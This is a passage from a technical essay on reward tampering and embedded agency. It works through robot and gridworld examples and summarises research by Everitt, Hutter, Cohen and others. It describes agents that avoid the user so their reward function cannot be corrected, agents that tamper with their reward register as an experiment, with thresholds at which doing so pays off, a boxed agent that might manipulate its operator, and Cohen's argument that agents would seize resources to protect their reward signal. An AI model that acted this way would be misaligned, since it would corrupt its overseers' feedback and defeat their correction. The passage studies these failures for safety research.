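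The aware agent scores the future with its initial function, which favours rocks. It predicts that a corrected successor would remove them, so it avoids the user and leaves the tiles alone. By the designer's standard it does worst of all, because it protects a mistaken goal. Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that its only reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it:

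- The function is private, meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the world. Otherwise the agent might rewrite it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The function carries no information about how the state will change. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- The score for each step depends only on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is then running.

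The unaware agent also starts out wanting rocks, but plans as though it will go on wanting them whatever happens. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, and it passes the user's tile. From the next step, it scores the future with the corrected function and gathers the diamond. This conclusion holds only if the reward function is private and the score depends only on the state. The function need not be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it will never observe later versions.

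The good result also depends partly on the layout. The agent has no reason to avoid or visit the user, so if the user's tile were far from every useful route, the agent would collect rocks without visiting the user. It would also walk over a sign-flipping tile if one were on its shortest path.

The choice between an aware and an unaware agent depends on which danger is greater. An aware agent guards its reward function against accidents and hackers, while an unaware one lets its user correct it. Everitt and Hutter point out that if the unaware agent has built helper agents, correcting its reward function may leave theirs unchanged.

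### What has changed in the model

Three separate changes are involved, and only one of them concerns what the agent wants:

- The utility function changes when the agent scores the future by fₖ instead of fₜ.
- The variables change when the model includes nodes for later policies, or for later reward functions together with the actions they lead to.
- The rule for predicting the agent's own acts changes when the model lets the later policy choose them, instead of assuming that the present plan continues.

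Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish the utility function from what they call "outcome principles". None of the three is a new kind of probability. Once the model includes the policy nodes, the aware value is an ordinary expectation with the present policy as its input.

A model without policy nodes could even imitate the aware value if it had a hidden variable for whether the patch is installed and its environment ignored the robot's inputs after installation. The robot would again expect 0.85 completed tasks. But those inputs would no longer be the robot's actions, and the environment hypothesis would have to contain whatever policy had taken over. That is easy if the new policy is to stand idle, but much harder if it is itself a Bayesian agent, because the hypothesis must then contain an agent as sophisticated as the one using it.

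### Embedded versions of AIXI

AIXI cannot meet that requirement. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them describes an environment that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not expect the game to change the player.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning to behave properly this time. If its record contains the actions it actually took, the record shows bad actions followed by bad results, which is also what it would show if AIXI had chosen those actions in a harmless room.

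An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, joint AIXI, which applies one universal distribution to the whole interleaved sequence. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn an environment that returns each action as the reward, though ordinary AIXI learns it easily. These action sequences are adversarial, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the predictions so that they sum to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments.

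The difficulty arises because the agent's own behaviour lies outside its hypothesis class. Researchers call this the grain of truth problem, and it also arises when several such agents must predict one another. One solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Agents that use one can belong to their own hypothesis class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats a very general form of the problem, in which the players know only that their game belongs to some countable class.

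*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) builds a broader theory on this idea. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The resulting mixture ρ consists of a self-model ρ(a | h), which predicts what the agent will do, and an environment model ρ(e | h, a). If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, the predictions of both models converge to the truth.

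Having a self-model does not guarantee that the agent plans with it. One of their designs, the "embedded best response", searches over all policies and ignores the self-model, so it still assumes that its plan will be carried out. Their one-step planner instead chooses the action that maximises

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · V_ρ(hae) ]

where V_ρ is the reward expected if the self-model's predictions govern every later action. (They also multiply r by 1 − γ, which only changes the scale.) In the ordinary recursion, the last term was a maximum over the next action. A one-step planner that counted completed tasks, and whose self-model predicted idleness after the patch, would correctly give the patch 0.85. A planner that looks two steps ahead before turning to its self-model would go back to 1.65, because it treats the second shift as its own free choice.

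An agent that plans one step at a time may reject a good plan because it doubts that it will follow through. Wyeth describes an agent that could reach a better island by jumping into the water and swimming, but could also choose to sink. If it doubts that it will swim, it may never jump and so never find out whether it would. He offered a theorem that enough self-trust makes such an agent nearly optimal, but has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their planners converge to optimal long-range planning, but only under additional assumptions about the mixture.

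Choosing an action can change the weights of an agent's hypotheses if they assign probabilities to its actions, which they do not in the ordinary model. Suppose the single-shift robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that tampering works and that it has no effect. It also believes that robots like itself tamper 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, perhaps because careless manufacturers produce both robots inclined to tamper and reward signals that can be tampered with. Conditioning on its own choice to tamper raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9. Tampering is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, more than the 0.82 from working. If the robot instead treats its choice as an intervention, the weights stay equal and tampering is worth only 0.525, so the robot chooses to work.

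Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning, the evidential approach, partly because it lets similar agents cooperate and partly because it suits current predictive models. In the robot's case, conditioning makes tampering attractive before the robot has any evidence from the register.

These theories correct the agent's predictions about itself, at least for agents with unlimited computing power, but they do not change its utility function. An embedded agent that maximises received reward still prefers 0.95 to 0.82 when it is sure that tampering works, and still accepts the patch.

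### A planner that assumes its plan will be carried out

The error to look for is assuming that the present policy will choose every later action, even after an event that would replace it. An agent that makes this error is indifferent to being rewritten. For example, if the patch did not speed up the arm, the unaware robot would score both options at 1.6, even though one of them halves the number of tasks it will complete.

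A test for the error keeps the immediate effects of the patch fixed and varies what the patched robot does next. If the robot worked in the second shift instead of standing idle, the aware score would rise from 0.85 to 1.65, while the unaware score would stay at 1.65. The test must score outcomes with the current reward function, because received rewards total 2 whatever the patched robot does, even in a correct model.

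A designer may also make the agent indifferent deliberately, since indifference lets a user correct the unaware agent in the gridworld. The designer can then use the unaware value to choose the agent's actions, but needs the aware calculation to forecast the results. For example, the unaware robot chooses the patch because it calculates a score of 1.65, but its owner should expect 0.85 completed tasks.

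## What experience can and cannot tell the agent about the source of its reward

In most of the examples so far, the designer specified where the robot's reward comes from. An agent that has to learn this may be able to represent an intervention on its reward without knowing what the result would be. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't learn from ordinary experience whether its reward tracks the task itself or the physical signal that delivers the reward. A sufficiently capable agent would then have a reason to find out by interfering with the signal.

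### Two explanations of an honest signal

The main example is a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the box is never wrong, the usual worry that the designer has measured the wrong thing does not apply.

Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent's own computation. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit the agent's whole history equally well.

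The two hypotheses make different predictions if the agent holds a sheet of paper with another number in front of the camera. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent then receives the number on the paper as its reward, rather than the number on the box. This contradicts the distal hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, so the agent starts maximising the number recorded by the camera.

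The agent can't refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because its reward does arrive through the camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen added that there are many such hypotheses. For example, the reward might equal the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the image. The test with the sheet of paper rules out the box as the source of reward but leaves the camera and the wire equally plausible.

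### The robot's choice over several episodes

To reproduce this with the robot, suppose that the register never sticks by accident. Under the proximal hypothesis the reward follows the register, and under the distal hypothesis it follows the task, whatever the register holds. The expected rewards are then:

| Hypothesis | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Distal (reward follows the task) | 0.8 | 0 |
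| Proximal (reward follows the register) | 0.8 | 0.95 |

If the robot works for n episodes and receives k rewards, both hypotheses give that record a probability of 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds between the hypotheses don't change, even after a thousand such episodes. Seeing whether the task is complete doesn't help either, because under both hypotheses the robot receives a reward exactly when the task is complete.

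With the original 10 per cent rate of accidental sticking, the robot could eventually distinguish the hypotheses by working honestly. In one episode out of 50 on average, the task would be incomplete and the register stuck. A robot that could see the task would then receive a reward that the distal hypothesis rules out. A robot that saw only its rewards would have to distinguish a reward rate of 0.82 from one of 0.8, and would need over 2,000 episodes on average to shift even odds to 20 to 1. An agent may therefore learn about its signal from accidental faults if they occur.

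Without accidents, the robot has to tamper to find out. Suppose it starts from even odds and considers tampering once, then keeping whichever action pays. The first attempt has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.475. If a reward arrives, the distal hypothesis is false, and the robot goes on tampering for 0.95 per episode. If none arrives, the weight on the proximal hypothesis falls to 0.025 / 0.525, or about 0.05, and the robot goes back to working for 0.8. Each later episode is therefore worth, on average,

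0.475 × 0.95 + 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.87125

Over n episodes the plan earns 0.475 + 0.87125(n − 1), against 0.8n for always working:

| Episodes | Always work | Tamper once, then keep whichever pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 4.83 |
| 20 | 16.00 | 17.03 |

The experiment reduces reward by 0.325 in the first episode and increases it by about 0.071 in each later one, so it raises total reward if the horizon is at least six episodes. If rewards continued indefinitely but the robot discounted them, the experiment would be worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.82.

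A failed attempt does not completely rule out a proximal reward, because tampering fails to jam the register one time in twenty. Another attempt would be worthwhile if at least 113 episodes remained.

### The assumptions behind the argument

Cohen and colleagues rest their argument on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
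2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, weighing the cost of an experiment against the value of what it would learn.
3. It is unlikely to have a large prior bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little according to both of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
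6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The last two lead to the paper's conclusion that the agent would protect its signal by seizing the resources people need to live. They don't affect what the agent comes to believe about its reward.

In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen defends the assumption that a very advanced agent would generate the relevant hypotheses by arguing that "if we humans are able to work out some possible answers", the agent should notice them too. An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't need that defence if its class contains both hypotheses about the source of its reward, and it plans rationally by definition. The conclusion then depends on the agent's prior and on how much reward it would give up to run the experiment. It also depends on how long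 the agent expects to keep earning rewards, since that determines whether a given loss is small.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that an agent's prior may strongly favour the distal hypothesis. Cohen accepts this for a program that has only played chess. The hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded is far simpler than the hypothesis that the world is a planet with a computer that simulates chess and gives a reward when its memory records a win. A program that can only move pieces would also struggle to design an experiment to distinguish the two.

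He replies that an agent doing economically useful work has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. The assumption only requires the prior to give this hypothesis non-negligible probability, not to favour it.

For the robot, tampering once is worthwhile when the number of episodes exceeds roughly 5.6/p − 5.7, where p is the prior weight on the proximal hypothesis. Lowering p to one in a hundred raises the threshold from six episodes to 556. Lowering it to one in a million raises the threshold to about 5.6 million, which an agent making ten choices a second would reach in about a week. A low prior can therefore keep the agent from trying the experiment, but this protection weakens as the agent's horizon grows.

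In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider the extreme case of AIXI. One of AIXI's many hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Cohen et al. expect this hypothesis to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true.

Their own design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), avoids the problem by maximising reward only for the current episode. BoMAI is a Bayesian agent in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the rewards it is trying to maximise. Under a further assumption about its prior, it eventually learns that intervening outside the room has no effect on those rewards. It may still have a reason to manipulate the operator, which Cohen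 described on the Hear This Idea podcast as bad but not a disaster.

One of the interviewers suggested that the designers could teach the agent the difference during training by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and marking the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the mark must also reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button. A revised proximal hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, then fits all the data. He acknowledged that such measures might make the proximal hypothesis complicated enough for an agent to ignore, and said he would like people to investigate this.

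An agent could also violate the assumption about planning. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each course of action by the worst outcome that any of its reasonably plausible hypotheses predicts. A pessimistic robot would judge tampering by the distal hypothesis, under which the experiment loses 0.8 and gains nothing, so it would work however many episodes remained. Honest experience would never rule out the distal hypothesis, so the robot would stay cautious, even though the same uncertainty makes an ordinary agent curious. Cohen's agent also asks a human mentor to act when all its options look bad, so that it can learn useful behaviour without experimenting.

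A different objection is that trained agents may not seek reward at all, but this concerns how training works rather than the evidence available to an ideal agent.

### When the agent never sees the true reward

By tampering with its reward signal, the robot can learn what its received reward depends on, but not which rewards the designer meant to give. An agent designed to pursue the intended reward, using the received reward only as evidence of it, would have to learn both.

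*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies this problem with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes the reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The agent knows neither Ṙ nor C. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew from the start which environment it was in.

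The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Without some assumption about how rewards are corrupted, no learning method can guarantee much lower regret than the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. The mirror image replaces the true reward Ṙ(s) with 1 − Ṙ(s) and undoes the swap in the corruption function, using C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves identically. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

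Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror image is then t − m. The two regrets are

M − G in the original, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image

They add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Choosing the environment in which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

For example, a robot might receive full reward in the shower, suspect that this reward is corrupt, and bake cakes instead. But as far as it can tell, the shower's reward could be accurate and the rewards for cakes corrupt.

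Even under modest assumptions, a Bayesian agent can have high regret. Suppose that some states are known to be safe, at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. For any q above 1, there are sets of environments in which an agent that maximises expected true reward has an average regret close to the maximum, for almost any prior. With 100 risky states, its long-run average regret is 0.99 per step. After exploring, the agent settles in the state whose observed reward seems the best evidence of a high true reward. But the set contains another environment with identical observations in which that state has the lowest true reward.

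### Feedback about other states

In this set-up, the agent can learn about a state's reward only from that state. If the shower corrupts the reward signal, the robot cannot detect the error from anything it observes elsewhere. The paper's remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent in state s receives a report on the reward of another state s′. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

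This helps if the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, and not on which state the report describes. Take two states whose true rewards are each 0 or 1, and suppose the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, each pair lists the rewards of state 1 and state 2, with a question mark for a reward the agent can't observe:

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
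|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, a fault in either state could explain one of the observations, but with decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt.

More generally, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. A report from a safe state is always right, and among more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong, so the majority is right. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero in the long run.

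Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations given to the agent in the laboratory could meet them, as could stories, which can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. For the robot with the register, an inspector could evaluate tampering while the robot was in an office with nothing to jam. However, if the inspector makes the same mistake everywhere, the reports are consistent across states, and the agent can't distinguish them from uncorrupted ones.

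If such feedback is unavailable, the paper suggests that the agent choose at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always going to the highest. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and the environment is as easy as before, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. The agent still doesn't know which states are corrupt, but it is unlikely to pick one.

### Why data cannot supply the likelihood

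An agent that learns the intended reward function f* directly, from the user's words and actions, faces the same obstacle. Besides a prior P(f*), Bayes' rule requires a likelihood

P(dₜ₊₁ | f*, sₜ, aₜ)

which is the probability of the user's next piece of data, given the intended reward function, the state and the action. This is the relationship that Everitt and colleagues leave to the designer, because the agent never observes the intended reward.

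Suppose an inspector approves 82 per cent of the robot's episodes. The intended reward might be 1 in 90 per cent of episodes, with an inspector who judges correctly nine times in ten:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Or it might be 1 in only 10 per cent of episodes, with an inspector who is wrong nine times in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

After an approval, the probability that the intended reward was 1 is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, in the first case and 0.01 / 0.82, or about 0.01, in the second. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart from further approvals and rejections, since both cases predict them at the same rate. The cases are mirror images, like the environments in the proof.

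One proposal derives the likelihood by assuming that users are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they make mistakes but are more likely to choose actions that serve their goals better. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption does not cover data the agent has tampered with, because a corrupted message need not resemble a rational person's choice. An agent with the wrong likelihood may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

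*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example of an agent that learns from a person's actions. Whenever the agent lets the person influence what happens in state 2, the person appears to try to stay there but ends up in state 1 half the time. The person may prefer state 2 and often fail to remain in it, or may prefer state 1 and succeed in reaching it half the time while the agent's sensors misreport the attempts. The agent would observe the same thing in either case. If it considers faulty sensors less likely, it will stay in state 2 permanently, which is the worst possible choice if the sensors are faulty.

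Decoupled feedback still requires a likelihood. The limit of q corrupt states is an assumption the designer has to supply about how reports relate to true rewards. Cohen argues that the proximal hypothesis can reappear here too. An agent that infers a person's goals from recorded actions might conclude that the person's goal was to enter human-like actions into the machine. He thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start than the corresponding hypothesis about rewards.

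### Reading too much into good behaviour

If the robot has no way to tamper with its reward signal, it will work just as hard whether it believes the proximal or the distal hypothesis. Its good behaviour under an honest signal is therefore not evidence that it believes the distal one. Even a designer who has watched it complete its task for years cannot conclude from that record that it has learned to value the task.

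If the robot could have tampered but did not, it was not certain of the proximal hypothesis, because a robot certain of it would have tampered immediately. The robot could still give the two hypotheses equal weight and have too few episodes left for an experiment to be worthwhile.

Suppose the designer tests such a robot in separate runs of five episodes, and the robot maximises only the rewards in the current run. It works in every episode of every run, and its odds never change. If the designer then lengthens the run to six episodes, the robot tampers in the first episode. If its reward comes from the register, the attempt is rewarded 95 per cent of the time, and the robot then tampers in the remaining five episodes as well.

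## What competent behaviour proves about a learned agent's causal model

Every robot discussed so far has had a model that somebody wrote down. A learned agent (a policy produced by training) has no explicit prior or graph to inspect. But an observer can see how well it acts, and several theorems show what an agent must have learned about its environment to act that well.

The best-known early attempt to link competence to an internal model is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. This function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state, so the theorem does not support the stronger claim people often take from it, that anything that controls a system well must contain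 a model of it. Newer theorems avoid the problem by requiring the agent to do well on many different tests.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent makes one decision in a causal influence diagram, and local interventions may change the environment beforehand. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to a constant or swapping 0 and 1. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and has to respond without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own.

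If an agent has no regret under any local intervention or random mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of its utility, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak arrows may be missing from the graph.

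An agent's choices can reveal an arrow in its causal model. Suppose the agent is an inspector, a program that reads the register after the robot has worked and either certifies the task as complete or refuses. A correct certificate scores 1, a wrong one scores −9 and a refusal scores 0, so the inspector should certify only if the task is complete with probability above 0.9. If the register reads 1 and nobody has interfered, that probability is 0.976 and the inspector certifies.

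Now a tester sets the register to 1 with probability q, otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the inspector the value of q. When the register reads 1,

P(D = 1 | R = 1) = 0.8 / (0.82 + 0.18q)

This falls to 0.9 when q is about 0.38, so a competent inspector stops certifying there. If the inspector believed the reward caused the task, its estimate would stay at 0.976 for every q and it would keep certifying. A switching point therefore shows which way the causal arrow points, and its location gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove their theorem by finding enough switching points to recover the whole upstream model.

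The inspector's decision has no effect on the task or the register, as the theorem requires. The theorem excludes decisions that influence utility through the environment, so it doesn't apply to the robot's choice between working and tampering. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, the case relevant to tampering.

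Neither result guarantees that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify one. An inspector trained only on untouched registers might never learn what to do when someone overrides one.

### Reaching goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

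A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An analyst can then use the policy to calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

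|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the goal depth is 401, the failure rate is 2 per cent and a tampering action jams the register 95 per cent of the time, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.016 of the truth. The bound is much less informative for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be about 0.002, so the agent might not know that the event is possible.

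The assumption about failure rates is demanding because it applies to the worst goal as well as the typical one. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals. The theorem therefore gave no useful guarantee about these agents. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

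Richens and colleagues prove that, for goals the agent must reach immediately after its first action, even optimal performance implies no bound on any transition probability. The robot can choose correctly between tampering and working if it has learned only which has the higher expected reward. It would make the same choice if the expected rewards were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.95 and 0.82. An agent that correctly tampers once may therefore have learned only this ranking, and nothing about how its reward arises.

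### Recovering a probability from bets

Nayebi proves a similar theorem that assumes only low average regret and allows stochastic policies. The proof reduces knowledge of the environment to a series of binary bets.

To see how it works, take a simplified robot whose only state is whether its register is free or stuck. The robot can see the register and can free it again. Tampering jams a free register with probability p = 0.95, and an analyst wants to recover p from the robot's choices:

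1. The analyst picks a number of trials, n, and a threshold k between 0 and n.
2. The robot receives a goal that it can reach in two ways. Its first move is a bet that tampering will jam the register either at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. Any two actions can serve as the signals for the two bets.
3. The robot makes the n attempts, freeing the register after each success, and reaches the goal if its bet was right.
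4. The analyst repeats this for every k from 0 to n and records qₖ, the probability that the policy bets on "at most k".

The number of successful attempts, X, has a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that X is at most k. The bet on "at most k" wins with probability F(k), and the bet on "more than k" wins with probability 1 − F(k). A perfect agent bets on "more than k" while F(k) is below one half and then switches. The switch comes at the median of X, which is always within 1 of np. Adding up the probabilities of betting on "more than k" therefore gives the median, and the estimate of p is

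p̂ = (1/n) · [ Σₖ (1 − qₖ) − 1/2 ]

With ten trials, a perfect robot bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 9. The sum is 10 and the estimate is (10 − 0.5)/10 = 0.95, which is exactly right, though partly by luck. If the analyst instead asks about working, which jams the register one time in ten, the robot bets on "more than k" only at k = 0 and the estimate is 0.05, so ten trials are enough to distinguish the two actions.

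A policy that chooses at random may not switch so cleanly. Let w be the probability it gives to the worse bet, and let the margin m be the distance between F(k) and one half. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best possible chance of success, and shows that it is at least

w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better bet wins 75 per cent of the time, the margin is 0.25 and the fraction equals 2/3. An agent with a regret of 0.02 on that bet can choose the worse option with a probability of at most 0.03. When a bet is nearly even, choosing the worse option adds almost no regret, so low regret does not constrain the choice. But only thresholds close to the average number of successes give nearly even bets, and Nayebi uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, to limit their number.

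### The size of the error

Suppose the analyst runs these tests for every transition and every threshold, and the agent's average regret is δ̄. For any margin γ between 0 and one half that the analyst chooses for the calculation, the average error of the estimates is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + (a term of order 1/n)

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The first part allows for the nearly even bets and the second for the agent's regret on the others. With a margin of 0.25, 400 trials and an average regret of 0.02:

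- t = √3 ≈ 1.73, so the first part is 1.73/20 ≈ 0.087.
- c = 2/3, so the second part is 0.02/(2/3) = 0.03.

The average error is at most about 0.12, ignoring the term of order 1/n, which would add about 0.009. The true error may be much smaller, since Chebyshev's inequality is loose for binomial distributions.

With an error of 0.12, the analyst could still see that tampering is far more likely than working to jam the register (a probability of 0.95 against 0.1). But the analyst could not reliably predict what the original robot will choose, because the expected rewards of tampering and working differ by only 0.13.

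More importantly, the bound is an average over all transitions. An environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 could fail every test on 10 of them and pass every test on the rest. Those 10 could be all the combinations for one action in one state, and that action could be tampering. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows what tampering would do.

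*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. It uses goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, so the agent's failures elsewhere don't matter. Outside the certified transitions, a model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour can differ from the true one. The procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, so a tester would have to measure how often tampering succeeds before certifying what an agent knows about it.

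### From the effects of actions to the source of reward

The models recovered from goals and bets give the probability of each next state after each action. Treating these probabilities as the effects of the actions requires assuming that choosing an action counts as an intervention on it. The assumption fails if something hidden influences both the action and its result, as the patients' ages did in the clinic's records. Nayebi allows for a partial failure by adding the maximum difference between the observed and interventional probabilities to the error bound. If they differ by up to 0.05, the bound of 0.12 becomes 0.17.

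With that assumption, competence at the right tests shows that a learned agent has the information to predict what tampering would do. Having this information is the weakest sense in which the agent could represent interventions on its reward signal. Competence does not show that the agent uses the information, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many different goals, so it does not apply to one that has only ever pursued a single reward.

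The more demanding reading involves setting the reward itself, and the recovered model is usually not enough for that. Suppose the state has two parts, X and Y, that change at the same moment, and that X causes Y. To plan, an agent needs only the joint probabilities of the next X and Y after each action. As Richens and colleagues note, almost any such set of probabilities is also compatible with Y causing X. For example, the joint probabilities of the robot's task and reward are compatible with either one causing the other, and an agent that knew only those probabilities could still reach every goal about the two as well as possible. The same problem arises if the task state, the register and the reward all change in the same step and the analyst wants to know whether the task state or the register causes the reward.

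A delay can help if the reward arrives one step after the task and the register take their values. The transition probabilities then include what happens next when the register is 1 and the task is incomplete. An agent must know whether a reward follows that state to be competent at many-step goals that involve it, though it can be competent at goals that never involve the state without knowing this.

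The inspector had to know the arrow's direction because the tester set the register without changing the task. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

Counterfactuals remain out of reach even if every transition probability is known exactly. Nayebi proves this with two models that use the same fair coin flip. Imagine each as a machine with a lamp and two buttons, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin that it flips before each press:

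| Machine | Button 0 | Button 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | lamp lights on heads | lamp lights on heads |
| Second | lamp lights on heads | lamp lights on tails |

Each button lights the lamp half the time on both machines, so an agent would do equally well on either with the same policy. Suppose somebody presses button 0 and the lamp lights, which means the coin landed heads. If they had pressed button 1 instead, the lamp would have lit on the first machine and stayed dark on the second. The transition probabilities don't determine which answer is right. A twin network could give an answer only after someone had specified how the coin affects what each button does.

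Competence on these tests does not show that a learned agent represents K_work, the value its register would have had in the same shift if it had worked. The exception is a deterministic environment, where the transition function already gives the result of every alternative action.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

A real robot may be unable to observe its register. Different hidden mechanisms can then produce the same observations, so in general good performance no longer reveals the underlying transition probabilities. Nayebi therefore has the agent bet on future observations and asks what the agent must remember in order to bet well.

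For example, suppose that a stuck register stays stuck for one more step, during which the robot stands idle and completes nothing. The robot has to bet on whether it will receive a reward in that step. Consider two histories that both end with a reward of 1:

- The robot tampered. The task is undone, so the register must be stuck, and another reward is certain.
- The robot worked. The register is stuck with probability 0.122, so another reward is unlikely.

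A robot that remembered only its last reward would treat the two cases alike. If the margin is 0.25, Nayebi's theorem implies that this robot's average regret over the two histories would be at least one third. A robot with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories, and this memory works like a belief about whether the register is stuck.

But the memory doesn't have to represent a register, because any hidden variable that gave the same predictions about reward would work equally well. The bets also don't show how confident the agent is, since it would bet the same way at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.9. To measure its confidence, a tester can offer it a choice between betting on the reward and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds.

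*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an analyst can recover the underlying transition probabilities even if all states look identical to the agent. This looks like the opposite result, but here the goals are defined in terms of the true states. An agent can reach such a goal without ever finding out that it has done so, but it needs to know the hidden probabilities to pick the better bet at the start. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A tester who can open the robot and look at the register can therefore learn more than one who can score only what the robot sees.

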